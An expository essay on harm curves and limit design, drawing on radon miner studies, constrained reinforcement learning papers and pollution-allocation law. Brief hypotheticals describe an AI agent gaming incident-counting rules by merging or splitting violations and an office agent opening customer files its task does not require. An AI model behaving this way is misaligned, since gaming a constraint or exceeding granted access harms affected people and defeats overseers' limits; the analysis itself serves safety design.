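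Errors in measured exposure flatten the harm curve because the highest readings include many overestimates. Suppose every violation has a true size of 10 and does 10 units of harm, but a faulty sensor records half of them as 5 and half as 15. The harm per recorded unit is then 2 for violations recorded as 5 and 0.67 for those recorded as 15, so the harm looks concave although the violations were identical. A second, independent sensor would reveal the error because its readings would average 10 in both groups, making the harm per unit equal. Exposure can also differ from the dose the victim receives. Animals in toxicity tests breathe less when a gas irritates their airways, so the concentration in the chamber overstates the dose in their lungs.

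In the early uranium mines, exposure figures often came from expert judgement and company records. Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues traced the exposures of 4,137 Colorado miners back to the original measurements and work records, and found a weaker effect of exposure rate than in the pooled data. A unit of exposure at 10 WL or more did 53 per cent as much damage as one at lower rates. They add that an earlier correction for measurement error had raised the estimated harm, particularly at high exposure rates, so 53 per cent may be too low. Lubin and colleagues' exponent of −1.21 for the most exposed miners also looks suspicious. If risk is roughly proportional to total exposure, that exponent implies that doubling the concentration, with the same working hours, would lower a miner's risk by 14 per cent. This could be due to chance, since the margin of error reaches −0.9, or to poor measurement.

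The early loss of the most vulnerable people can also make a harm look concave. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers are frail, and that each unit of annual exposure kills 20 per cent of the frail workers and 1 per cent of the others each year. In the first year, three units kill 2.6 times as many people as one unit. By the sixth year, nearly all the frail workers exposed to three units a year have died, and the death rate among the survivors is 3.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent among those exposed to one unit. Three times the exposure now seems less than twice as deadly, although the risk to each type of person has not changed. A study that begins with people already in the job covers only the later years. Researchers can check for this effect by following everyone from their first exposure, including those who leave.

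The Wismut records have gaps of this kind. Kreuzer and colleagues had no cause of death for 44 per cent of the employees who died before 1970, against 3.5 per cent of later deaths. The gaps are mainly for men who died young and soon after exposure, when the risk from radon is highest. Another 1,067 employees died of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, and some of them might otherwise have died of lung cancer. Both problems would make the very high exposures of the early years look less harmful than they were.

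Researchers can check this by leaving out the early years. Richardson, Rage and colleagues (2022), in *Lung Cancer and Radon*, studied 57,873 miners who started work in 1960 or later, when exposures were lower and records better. The harm per unit of exposure still fell as the exposure rate rose. It also fell among the later Wismut employees alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Experiments on cells and animals show the effect too. The evidence suggests that the inverse exposure-rate effect is real at high total exposures, but that its size is uncertain.

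Harm that is proportional to the size of a violation can look concave when the data combine victims who are harmed at different rates. Suppose the robot makes one-minute noises in residential streets, where each minute does 10 units of harm, and ten-minute noises on an industrial estate, where each minute does 2. In the combined data, a one-minute noise does 10 units of harm and a ten-minute noise does 20, so harm per minute seems to fall as noises get longer. But harm is proportional to time in both places, and moving the ten-minute noises to the residential streets would be a serious mistake, because each would do 100 units of harm instead of 20. Comparing noises of different lengths within each place avoids this error.

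A levelling damage curve can be valid even when victims differ in sensitivity. If some residents wake after one minute of noise and others only after five, no individual's response levels off smoothly, but the combined response of the street may. That combined curve is the right one for deciding how to divide noise between nights, provided the same residents hear all of it.

### Beyond the largest recorded violation

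A curve that flattens over the observed sizes gives no evidence about larger ones. Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues found that the risk of lung cancer rose linearly with total exposure and began to bend only above about 1,200 WLM. Records that stopped at 1,000 WLM would have given no reason to expect the bend and no way to predict its direction.

Extrapolating to lower exposures is also risky. The mines in Lubin and colleagues' data had an average concentration of 2.8 WL, about 400 times that of an average American home. Extending the inverse exposure-rate effect down to household levels, where it probably fades, would exaggerate the danger of radon at home. Studies of the general population provide a direct check on such estimates, and *Lung Cancer Attributable to Indoor Radon Exposure in France* reports that they agree with the results from miners at the exposures found in homes.

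Without direct checks, a known range of exponents can help. The American committee that sets emergency limits for airborne chemicals often has data for only some exposure times. If it knows a tolerable concentration for eight hours and needs one for a single hour, an exponent of 1 would allow eight times the concentration, while an exponent of 3 would allow only twice. The committee defaults to 3 when extrapolating from long exposures to short ones and to 1 when extrapolating from short to long, which gives the stricter limit in both cases. These defaults are reasonable because most measured exponents lie between 1 and 3. Nobody has measured a comparable range for violations by AI systems.

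Logs of AI violations are particularly prone to this problem, because small incidents are common and large ones are rare. Suppose an office agent sometimes opens customer files that its task doesn't require. In one year it has 10,000 incidents of 10 files each, with an average harm of 3.2 units per incident, and 30 incidents of 100 files each, with an average harm of 10. The harm per file is 0.32 in the small incidents and 0.1 in the large ones, so merging small incidents into large ones seems to reduce the total harm.

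An incident could also end in a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm, such as a criminal getting hold of the files, even if none has so far. When none of $m$ incidents has ended in disaster, the chance of disaster per incident could still be as high as about $3/m$, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the 30 large incidents that is 10 per cent, so the expected harm from disasters could be as high as about 1,000 units per incident, or 10 per file. For the 10,000 small incidents it is 0.03 per cent, so the expected harm is at most about 0.6 units per file. The log is therefore consistent with large incidents doing anywhere from a third as much harm per file as small ones to more than ten times as much. Another 10,000 small incidents would hardly narrow this range.

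Even this rough bound is unavailable for sizes that the log doesn't contain. The averages in the example follow $\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the number of files, but they fit $\sqrt{x} + (x/200)^4$ equally well, since the two formulas differ by less than 1 per cent at 100 files. At 1,000 files, the second formula gives 21 times as much harm as the first.

The way an operator compiles the log can also make harm appear to level off as violations get larger when it doesn't. If the operator logs small violations only when a customer complains, the log will omit the harmless ones and overstate the average harm of small violations. Auditing a random sample of the agent's actions would correct this. Large incidents may also look mild because a supervisor cut them short. Their recorded harm then depends on how quickly the supervisor acted, and similar incidents would do more harm if nobody was watching.

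An operator has better grounds for expecting a ceiling on harm when they know what sets it. If the company has 5,000 customers, the agent can expose at most 5,000 people. That limits the number of victims, but not what a thief might do to each of them. The operator can also stage large violations in a copy of the system filled with invented customers. This would show how many files the agent can reach and how long supervisors take to stop it, but not what thieves would do with real customers' files.

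## What limit suits a concave, mixed or unknown harm?

After its sleep trial, the town knows roughly how much sleep residents lose to a noise of one to eight minutes, but its rule limits only the total number of minutes. It could instead limit the total sleep lost, limit the number of disturbances, or combine several limits. If it knew the harm curve exactly, one limit on harm would be enough. The less it knows about the curve, the more it needs limits that work for several possible shapes.

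### Charging for the harm

A budget can limit the harm directly:

$$h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_T) \le H,$$

where $H$ is the total harm that the town will accept. Take the earlier robot, with 100 nights and a harm of $1 + x$ on a night with $x$ noisy minutes. If $H$ is 20, the robot may make one minute of noise on ten nights or 19 minutes on one night, but no schedule can do more than 20 units of harm. The limit of 10 minutes allowed up to 110.

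The robot's best plan also changes, from six seconds of noise every night under the limit on minutes to one minute on each of ten nights. With the square-root gain, $x$ minutes of noise in a night give a gain of $\sqrt{x}/(1+x)$ per unit of harm, which is highest at one minute. The robot's total gain falls from 31.6 to 10, so the delivery company loses about two thirds of what it gained from the noise.

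A concave harm function makes a CMDP no harder to solve, provided that the harm depends only on the current state and action. Concave functions make many other optimisation problems harder, because a method that makes small improvements can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In a CMDP, the expected total cost is a sum in which the cost of each state-action pair is multiplied by how often the agent visits it. Replacing each violation $x$ with $h(x)$ keeps this sum linear in the number of visits, however curved $h$ is. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this linearity makes the ordinary CMDP a convex problem. Under mild conditions, methods that adjust a penalty weight on cost can therefore find the best permitted policy.

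A charge per incident needs a memory. Suppose the robot is noisy at five past two in the morning. If it was already noisy a minute earlier, the residents are awake and lose about 2 more minutes of sleep. If it was quiet, the same action in the same street wakes them and costs 14. The state must therefore record whether an incident is under way. With $y = 1$ if it is and $y = 0$ if not, the cost of a violation $x > 0$ is

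$$F(1 - y) + ax.$$

If an incident ends only after five quiet minutes, the state also has to include a count of those minutes. A charge that depends on the time between noises needs a longer count, because the town found that a second noise did less harm after ten minutes and more after two hours. A robot that serves 25 streets needs a separate count for each. A neural network can easily take 25 extra inputs, but a method that lists every possible state becomes impractical with so many combinations.

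Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point about budgets in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, two routes lead to the same state, but an agent that takes one of them arrives with its budget of one unit used up. A rule based only on the current state and action cannot forbid a further unit after that route and allow it after the other.

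Another approach is to compute the charge from the whole record after an episode ends. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present a training method that can constrain the average of any bounded function of an episode, which could be the number of incidents or the harm after habituation. The agent would still need to observe whether an incident is under way before it could act on that.

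Charging for harm works only as well as the estimate of $h$. If the town charges $1 + x$ but the true harm is $x^2$, its budget of 20 permits a single 19-minute noise, which does 361 units of harm.

### Counting incidents

If most of the harm is a fixed amount per incident, a designer can count incidents without knowing the harm curve. The total depends on what is counted. Suppose a robot exceeds its speed limit on steps 10 to 19, on step 50 and on steps 120 to 123 of one episode. It has 15 violating steps, three incidents and one episode with a violation. A binary cost, such as the one in Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, gives a total of 15. The probabilistic constraint that Mestres and colleagues describe limits the chance that the agent leaves the safe states at any point in an episode, so it counts this episode once.

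A limit on violating steps also limits incidents, since each incident contains at least one violating step, but only crudely. Suppose each incident does 10 units of harm and each violating step adds 1. A limit of 25 steps permits 25 one-step incidents, which do 275 units of harm in total, but forbids a single incident of 26 steps, which would do 36.

Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable limit on total cost can also guarantee a low probability of violation, though the two constraints are not equivalent. For example, if an agent is limited to an average of 0.05 violating steps per episode, at most 5 per cent of episodes can contain a violation. But if its violations always come in runs of 50 steps, at most 0.1 per cent of episodes can contain one, which may be far stricter than the designer intended.

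The main objection to counting comes from the economics of crime. George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that penalties should rise with the size of the offence. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Economists call the incentive not to go further "marginal deterrence", and a limit that only counts violations provides none. A robot that may disturb ten nights, and gains from every extra minute of noise, would be noisy all night on all ten. If $x$ minutes of noise in a night cause $1 + x$ units of harm, ten eight-hour nights cause 4,810 units.

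A limit of $n$ incidents bounds the total harm only if the harm from a single incident has some maximum $M$. The total is then at most $nM$. Such a limit suits the repeated disclosure of one patient's diagnosis to a village much better than it suits noise.

A designer can restore some deterrence by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, or by removing what the agent gains from continuing, as two of Lamb and colleagues' penalties did.

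Agents may also merge or split incidents to suit the rule. Suppose an incident ends after five quiet minutes, and the robot has two noisy jobs an hour apart. If it beeps every four minutes in between, the town records one incident instead of two, and the residents lie awake for an extra hour. If the town limits the length of an incident instead, the robot can pause for just over five minutes and start a new incident. An agent can also lower a count that leaves out short incidents, as SAIFI does for power cuts, by splitting a long incident into short ones.

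Lamb and colleagues' agents grouped more calls into each turn when turns were scarce, so trained systems could plausibly adjust in this way. The town can discourage this by limiting minutes as well as incidents, since every beep then uses up some of the allowance. It should also base the gap that ends an incident on how long residents take to get back to sleep.

### Treating violations as possible endings

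Some training methods treat each violation as something that might have ended the agent's task. In the method of Milosevic and colleagues, a violation of size $c$ multiplies the reward for that step, and for everything after it, by $e^{-\lambda c}$. This is the chance that the agent "survives" the violation, although the simulation itself carries on. If $G$ is the agent's total cost up to a randomly chosen moment in the episode, the constraint is

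$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big] \ge \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the lowest acceptable chance of survival.

The chance of not surviving is the average of $1 - e^{-\lambda G}$, the saturating harm from the earlier tables, where $G$ is the total cost of an episode. This fits the surgery's automated receptionist almost exactly. If each episode concerns one patient and each disclosure costs one unit, then with $\lambda$ at about 0.105 the chance of surviving the episode equals the expected share of villagers who still don't know. When $\lambda$ is very small, the harm is nearly proportional to cost, as in an ordinary budget, and when it is very large, every episode with a violation counts about once, whatever its total cost.

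Because $e^{-\lambda G}$ is a convex function of $G$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big] \ge e^{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[G]}.$$

For a given average cost, survival is therefore lowest when every episode has the same cost, and higher when a few episodes contain most of it. Of the two policies based on Tetteh and Fleming's example, the steady one has a cost of 10 in every run and the bursty one has a cost of 100 in a tenth of runs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, survival at the end of a run is 0.37 for the steady policy and 0.90 for the bursty one. Requiring survival of at least 0.5 would therefore rule out the steady policy and allow the bursty one, which Tetteh and Fleming classify as unsafe.

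This advantage applies only to concentration across episodes. Within an episode, $G$ is a plain sum, so ten violations of one unit, once they have all occurred, reduce survival as much as one violation of ten units. A designer who wants to favour fewer incidents within an episode would still need to add a penalty for each incident.

The constraint also does not bound the average cost, as Milosevic and colleagues prove with a single-decision problem. If the bursty policy's bad runs cost 10,000 instead of 100, its average cost rises from 10 to 1,000, but its survival stays at 0.90. The score does limit how often bad runs occur. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a survival of 0.90 means that at most 10.5 per cent of runs can cost 30 or more, but those runs can exceed 30 by any amount.

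A minimum survival is equivalent to a maximum average cost when total costs follow an exponential distribution, because survival then equals $1/(1 + \lambda\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the mean total cost. Milosevic and colleagues looked for this distribution in agents trained without constraints. Total costs came close to it in the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, but not in CarButton, a navigation task for a simulated car.

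The researchers then trained agents on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection for comparing safe-learning methods, with a budget of 25 per episode. After a million steps, one of their two survival methods, VT-MPO, met the budget on six tasks, and the other, AS-SAC, met it on five. The average costs on four of the tasks are revealing. CPO is a standard method for ordinary budgets, and the last column shows an agent with no constraint:

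| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | CPO | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.3 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 254 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.6 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 979 |
| PointGoal | 59.6 | 57.6 | 32.8 | 56.5 |
| CarButton | 303 | 311 | 41.0 | 250 |

CPO ended with a cost fairly close to 25 on all four tasks. The survival methods had either almost no cost or as much as the unconstrained agent. They still moved on the running tasks, where their costs were low. On Ant, AS-SAC earned 2,779 units of reward and CPO earned 1,522, partly because CPO learns more slowly from the same amount of experience. With three million steps, AS-SAC also met the PointGoal budget, at an average cost of 23.3.

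A rough calculation shows why a survival method may find it hard to use a moderate part of a budget. On HalfCheetah, AS-SAC earned 8,797 at a cost of 975 when $\lambda$ was 0.005, and 2,918 at a cost of 2.2 when $\lambda$ was 0.05. Suppose, then, that speeding triples the reward per step and costs one unit per step, and that the agent discounts later reward by 1 per cent a step. Speeding all the time is worth

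$$\frac{3e^{-\lambda}}{1 - 0.99e^{-\lambda}},$$

and never speeding is worth $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The first is greater when $\lambda$ is below about 0.02, and the second when it is above. In this simple model no value of $\lambda$ makes speeding on a modest share of steps the agent's single best choice. Milosevic and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule in their main experiments and did not adjust it to bring the cost towards 25.

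Unlike flat charges, the method gives an agent no extra reason to violate once it has already done so. An earlier violation shrinks all the later reward and the penalty for violating again in the same proportion, so the agent's best next action stays the same. However, the published costs are averages, so they don't show whether the agents concentrated their violations in a few episodes.

In a related approach, a violation may end the training episode. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to train a simulated two-armed spacecraft that catches tumbling debris. They found a fault in the usual way of setting the chance of termination, which is to scale each violation by the largest one anywhere in the task. If violations reach 100 units during the approach, for example, a violation of 2 units during the capture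 barely raises the chance of termination, even if it ruins the grip. They split each such constraint into a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies on contact, each with its own scale. The trained spacecraft succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. Scaling by the largest violation would be a particularly poor choice for a harm with a fixed cost, because small incidents would carry almost no chance of termination.

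### Limits designed to prevent bursts

Other recent alternatives to the cumulative budget mostly address the opposite danger. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, allow a cost of up to $\tau$ at each decision and add up only the excess,

$$\max(c_1 - \tau, 0) + \max(c_2 - \tau, 0) + \dots,$$

so a cheap step can't offset an expensive one. This suits a harm that is absent below a threshold. But if $\tau$ is 0.1 minutes, the robot can make six seconds of noise on all hundred nights, doing 110 units of harm, with no recorded violation.

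Guarantees about learning have the same gap. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total excess grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* gives a guarantee of the same order for its "positive" violation, which doesn't let episodes below the limit offset those above it. Under these guarantees, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, but the number of violations may keep growing. For example, an excess of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in episode $t$ adds up to only about 199 over 10,000 episodes, but every episode contains a violation, so if each violation does one unit of fixed harm, the total harm is at least 10,000. The guarantees don't exclude this behaviour, though nothing suggests that the algorithms show it.

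A peak-cost constraint limits the largest cost at any single step of an episode. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose it for tasks in which one severe violation can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small. A limit of zero bans all violations, which is safe for every shape of harm. Any higher limit permits a small violation at every step.

A peak constraint is also harder to train with than a penalty on harm, because the peak value in an episode is not a sum over visits to states. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that even a problem with two states can have a duality gap, so adjusting a penalty on the peak may never lead to the best permitted policy. Their method trains the agent on the larger of the predicted excess over the limit and a scaled-down measure of the reward objective.

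Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected remaining cost at every point the agent can reach. This stops low early costs from offsetting high later ones. Suppose the agent discounts later costs by 1 per cent a step and has a budget of 10. If the budget applies only to the total measured from the start, the agent can wait 100 steps and then commit a violation of about 27, because discounting reduces that to 10. Under Gan and Mandal's constraint, with a limit of 10 everywhere, a violation that is certain to happen can never exceed 10.

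The constraint still permits 0.1 units at every step forever, because the discounted total of future units is then always exactly 10. If the harm from $x$ units in a night is $1 + x$, this adds up to 11,000 units of harm over 10,000 nights.

Under this constraint, the agent may also need memory. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, two starting points lead to the same job, which yields one unit of reward and one unit of cost. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting point and 1 from the other. An agent that considers only its current state must always refuse the job, while one that remembers where it started can take it half the time. Finding even a near-optimal policy without memory is computationally intractable in general, but they give an efficient algorithm for policies that use the history.

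### When the shape is unknown

Suppose now that the robot will use its whole budget of 10 minutes, and the town knows only that the harm of a noisy night is either $1 + x$ or $x^2$. One way to choose between schedules is by regret, the extra harm compared with the best schedule for the true curve. Three schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Harm if $1 + x$ | Harm if $x^2$ | Largest regret |
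|---|---|---|---|
| One night of 10 minutes | 11 | 100 | 99 |
| Ten nights of 1 minute | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| A hundred nights of 0.1 minutes | 110 | 1 | 99 |

The middle schedule is never the best of the three, but its largest regret is 9, the lowest maximum regret of any possible schedule. Dividing the minutes equally between $n$ nights does $n + 10$ units of harm under the first curve and $100/n$ under the second, so the regrets are $n - 1$ and $100/n - 1$. These are equal at $n = 10$, and any other number of nights makes one regret larger. Dividing the minutes unequally would only add to the harm under the second curve.

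The best number of nights depends on the scale of the two curves, but not very strongly. It would be 19 if the second harm were $4x^2$ and 5 if it were $x^2/4$.

Minimising regret ignores how likely each curve is. If the town is 90 per cent sure that the harm is $1 + x$, it could minimise the expected harm instead. The expected harm is 19.9 for one burst, 19.0 for ten nights and 15.0 for three nights. A single burst is the best choice only if the town is more than 98 per cent sure of the concave curve.

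The town also needs a rule that leads the robot to such a schedule. Suppose it sets each of the following limits so that ten nights of one minute are just within it. The greatest harm that the robot could then do over the hundred nights is:

| Limit | If harm is $1 + x$ | If harm is $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes in total | 110 | 100 |
| 1 minute a night | 200 | 100 |
| 10 noisy nights | No limit but the length of the night | No limit but the length of the night |
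| A charge of $1 + x$, up to 20 | 20 | 361 |
| A charge of $x^2$, up to 10 | 132 | 10 |
| 10 minutes in total, on at most 10 nights | 20 | 100 |
| 10 minutes in total, at most 1 a night | 110 | 10 |
| 10 minutes in total, on at most 10 nights, at most 1 a night | 20 | 10 |

Only the last rule keeps the harm low under both curves. The reason is clearest for a harm that combines all the terms, $F + ax + bx^2$. With at most $n$ incidents, a total of at most $B$ and no incident larger than $m$, the total harm can't exceed

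$$nF + aB + bmB.$$

The count limits the fixed costs, the total limits the harm that is proportional to size, and the cap keeps the accelerating harm within a multiple of the total.

With these numbers the limit on total minutes is redundant, because ten nights of at most one minute can't exceed ten minutes. It becomes useful when the other two limits are looser. If the town allows 15 noisy nights and 2 minutes a night but keeps the total at 10 minutes, the worst cases are 25 and 20, and the robot has more freedom to choose the nights when noise is most useful. The nightly cap must still be looser than the six-second one that backfired earlier.

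A CMDP can include all three limits. The count and the total are ordinary costs, with the incident record in the state, and the cap removes some of the available actions. If an incident can last for many steps, the cap has to apply to the whole incident, so the state must also record its size so far. The limits on the count and the total would hold only on average, so the robot could exceed them in some months. To enforce them every month, the designer would have to include in the state how much of each limit has been used and forbid any action that would exceed what is left.

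### Why cap the size of a harm that looks concave?

Suppose the town's records all fit $1 + x$. A ten-minute burst then does 9 units less harm than ten one-minute incidents. But a long noise might occasionally cause a disaster that no short one does, such as a crash by a sleepless driver. If such a disaster does 10,000 units of harm, the burst stops being less harmful once its chance of causing one reaches 0.09 per cent, or about one in 1,100.

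The town will probably never have enough evidence to rule out a risk that small. By the earlier rule for events that have never happened, it would need about 3,300 ten-minute noises without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 0.09 per cent. Only short noises happen often enough to reach such numbers. The town knows how much it would save by concentrating the noise but has no good upper limit on what it might lose, so a cap is sensible even if every recorded incident fits a concave curve.

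A cap need not sacrifice much. In the sleep trial, the loss per minute of noise was lowest at about five minutes, and the longest noise tested lasted eight minutes. An eight-minute cap lets the robot use the length that does the least harm per minute, and stops it from making noises longer than any tested. A known ceiling on the harm can help justify a higher cap.

The town may want to raise the cap as it gains experience. To avoid the kind of drift that preceded the *Challenger* disaster, it could decide in advance how many noises to test at each new length and how much lost sleep would make it stop.

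## Who bears a concentrated harm, and is that acceptable?

The town limits the number and length of noises but not where the delivery robot makes them, so the robot could obey every limit and still make all ten of its noises outside the same house. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about concentrating harm on particular people and places, mostly in the context of pollution.

### Why separating activities can beat mixing them

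Suppose a town has two buildings with two rooms each and needs space for two metal workshops and two recording studios. A workshop makes enough noise to ruin any recording in the same building. Putting one workshop and one studio in each building would ruin the recordings in both studios, but all four businesses can work if the workshops share one building and the studios share the other.

Economists call the noise a detrimental externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. They call a set of possible outcomes convex if the average of any two outcomes is also possible. Each building can give the town two working workshops or two working studios, but not one of each, so its set of outcomes isn't convex. William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that a detrimental externality can also make a whole economy's set of possible outcomes nonconvex. *Externalities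 and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty, 2006) explains that their result holds only if the damage to the victim firms is large enough.

One cause is a ceiling on harm. Murty describes an argument by David Starrett, also from 1972, that pollution can reduce a firm's output only to zero, because the firm can always shut down. After that, more pollution does no damage to the firm. John Boyd and John Conley objected in 1997 that land, air and water can absorb only so much waste, which limits how much pollution any victim can face. Murty replies that their argument applies to the resources that absorb the waste, but doesn't remove the problem for the pollution itself, which firms can keep adding to.

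The standard remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the damage done by one more unit. But once a studio has closed, more noise does it no further damage, so the tax is zero and gives the workshop next door no reason to leave. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (Baumol and Oates, 2012) concludes that society may have to choose among many arrangements, each of which any small change would make worse, and that prices may lead away from the best one. *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages* (Helfand and Rubin, 1994) treats that choice as a problem for environmental policy. Economists citing it have since written about marine reserves, connected wildlife habitats and trade that separates industries.

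These models mostly concern firms. A studio's owner loses at most the value of the business, and may be able to open another elsewhere. For a person, the maximum harm may be permanent illness or death.

### Three units of pollution and three men

Rowell applies the question to people's health. In her example, a regulator allocates three units of a pollutant among three men. One unit does a man 4 units of harm, and three units do him 7. The total harm is 12 if each man gets one unit and 7 if one man gets all three. Rowell calls the difference of 5 "supplemental harm" because it comes only from how the regulator allocates the pollutant. She suggests that silica and asbestos can follow this pattern.

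The formula

$$h(x) = 8\,(1 - 2^{-x})$$

gives both of her figures. It also gives 6 for two units and a ceiling of 8, which will be useful below.

Her example holds total exposure constant, but real decisions often change it. A waste dump in empty country exposes fewer people than one in a city, which reduces harm whatever the shape of the curve. In the pollution model of Goodkind and colleagues, the choice of where to cut emissions depended more on where people lived than on the curve. So the success of a remote dump is not in itself evidence for concentrating exposure.

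### Legal tools for moving pollution around

Rowell argues that governments already influence who is exposed to which pollutants, usually without considering the effect on total harm. Zoning, permits and nuisance law determine where factories and dumps can go. Putting factories together doesn't always concentrate exposure, because wind and water carry pollution away. Tall chimneys spread it more widely than short ones, so technical standards also affect who is exposed.

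Regulators can also vary how strictly they enforce the rules. Rowell suggests they could concentrate pollution by relaxing standards for polluters in the same area, or spread it by being lenient with the first polluter in an area and stricter with each later one. They could also spend clean-up money wherever it prevents the most harm.

Permit trading moves pollution in a less predictable way. The government fixes total emissions, and firms buy and sell the right to emit. Suppose two factories each emit two units, and each stands next to a different house. On the curve above, the total harm is $6 + 6 = 12$. If one factory sells the right to emit one unit to the other, one house gets one unit and the other gets three, and the total harm falls to $4 + 7 = 11$. With a convex harm of $x^2$, the same trade would raise the total from 8 to 10. Rowell warns that a market can add to the harm either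 by creating a local concentration of pollution, called a hot spot, or by failing to create one.

In *Hormesis, Hotspots and Emissions Trading*, Wiener (2004) separates two worries about hot spots, that they are harmful and that they are unfair. The trade between the two factories reduces the harm but distributes it less equally. Wiener would keep the market but have firms trade risk instead of emissions, or pay taxes on risk. On the curve above, a factory might need four permits for its first unit, two more for its second and one more for its third. This is like charging the delivery robot for harm instead of minutes, and it makes additional pollution cheapest where people already breathe the most.

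Small trades may also fail to reach the best allocation. Suppose Larry has asthma and suffers twice as much as the others from any dose, and currently receives all three units, for a harm of 14. Moving one unit to Tom raises the total harm to $12 + 4 = 16$. Moving two brings it back to 14, and moving all three lowers it to 7. A regulator who considered moving only one unit at a time would therefore leave all three with Larry.

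*Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on a proposal to price emissions by the damage from each source, describes a similar problem in real estimates. In many heavily populated American counties, the estimated damage from one more unit of nitrogen oxides was negative, so extra pollution appeared to help. The comment argues that trading ratios based on these estimates would have unattractive results and are unlikely to be efficient.

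Trading may matter less for the most local hazards. According to Weisbach (2023), hazardous air pollutants and hazardous waste are the most important exceptions to the widespread use of environmental trading in the United States. Adelman (2014), in *Unfounded Fears About Pollution Trading and Hotspots*, finds that industrial sources rarely account for more than 10 per cent of the cancer risk from toxic substances in outdoor air. Vehicles and small sources account for most of it, so trading between factories has little potential to create hot spots, and must have equally little potential to concentrate these pollutants usefully. Adelman finds the same pattern down to census tracts, but these typically hold thousands of people, so a few houses beside a large plant could still be an exception.

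### What Larry could object to

Concentrating the pollutant spares Tom and Dick 4 units of harm each, but harms Larry by 3 units more than sharing would. Rowell accepts that fairness may be a good enough reason to spread a pollutant even when spreading does more harm. She treats the total harm and the fairness of its distribution as separate questions, and says that policymakers need to know the total before they can debate whether the distribution is fair.

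She also concedes that the curves are uncertain, especially at low doses and for mixtures of chemicals, and that health is only one aim of environmental law. The uncertainty gives Larry another reason to object, because he alone suffers the extra harm if the curve steepens where the regulator expected it to flatten.

Larry did not agree to take all three units, but the three men did not agree to take one each either, so the lack of consent counts against both plans. But concentration lets Tom and Dick decide at Larry's expense, and they would outvote him even if it increased the total harm. In Rowell's example of a convex harm, a man who receives one unit suffers a harm of 1, and a man who receives three suffers a harm of 7. Giving all three units to Larry then raises the total from 3 to 7, but still spares Tom and Dick a harm of 1 each. Majority support is therefore no evidence that concentrating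 a harm reduces it.

A national store for nuclear waste concentrates the risk in one place. *Environmental Risk and the Iron Triangle* (Shrader-Frechette, 2015) argues that industry, government and their contractors promoted a permanent store at Yucca Mountain despite strong public opposition and considerable scientific uncertainty. Storing the waste in one place might well do less total harm than leaving it in many, but that wouldn't resolve objections to how the authorities chose the site.

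The burden also tends to fall on people who are already badly off. Rowell cites a 1983 government study of eight southeastern American states, which found that three quarters of the hazardous waste landfills it examined were in poor communities of colour. Researchers disagree about the cause. Vicki Been argued in the 1990s that poor people may move near a landfill after it is built, while Robert Bullard maintained that the disparities already existed when the authorities chose the sites. If Been is right, choosing sites fairly wouldn't keep the burden fairly distributed for long.

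A flattening curve adds to this tendency. Suppose Larry already breathes three units of pollution from an old factory, and the regulator has three more to place. Giving them to Larry adds only 0.9 units of harm, compared with 7 if Tom takes them and 8.5 if the men take one each. A regulator who wants the lowest total harm will therefore choose Larry, who is already the worst off. Cleaning his air a little will then seem pointless, because removing one of his six units lowers his harm by only about 0.1. A farmer can reasonably treat the soil in a tractor lane this way, but Larry, unlike soil, has a claim to fair treatment.

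### Payment, lotteries and taking turns

Tom and Dick could pay Larry. If a unit of harm is worth the same amount of money to each man, payments worth 1.5 units each would leave Larry no worse off than under sharing. They could pay 3.5 each, covering all 7 units of his harm, and still be better off than under sharing, where each suffers 4.

Rowell notes that concentration can pass the economists' Kaldor–Hicks test, which is met if the winners could in theory compensate the losers. The test doesn't require Tom and Dick to pay Larry, and he gets nothing if they don't. Money may also be a poor substitute for health, particularly if the disease appears decades later. If the regulator looks for whoever will accept the smallest payment, it will probably find someone poor.

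A lottery would give each man a one-in-three chance of 7 units of harm, or 2.3 units on average. Before the draw, a man who cared only about his average harm would prefer this to a certain 4 units, so all three might agree to it. Rowell mentions a limited form of randomisation as one option where communities have equally strong claims to protection. If Larry has asthma, his claim is stronger and an equal lottery would be unfair to him. A lottery also requires several suitable sites.

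Taking turns avoids leaving one man with the whole burden, but it may lose the saving. Suppose the regulator has three units to place in each of three years. The total harm depends on whether each year's exposure does its damage afresh or adds to what a man has already received:

| Who receives the three units each year | Harm starts afresh each year | Harm depends on the total received |
|---|---|---|
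| Each man takes one | 36 | 21 |
| A different man takes all three each year | 21 | 21 |
| Larry takes all three every year | 21 | 8 |

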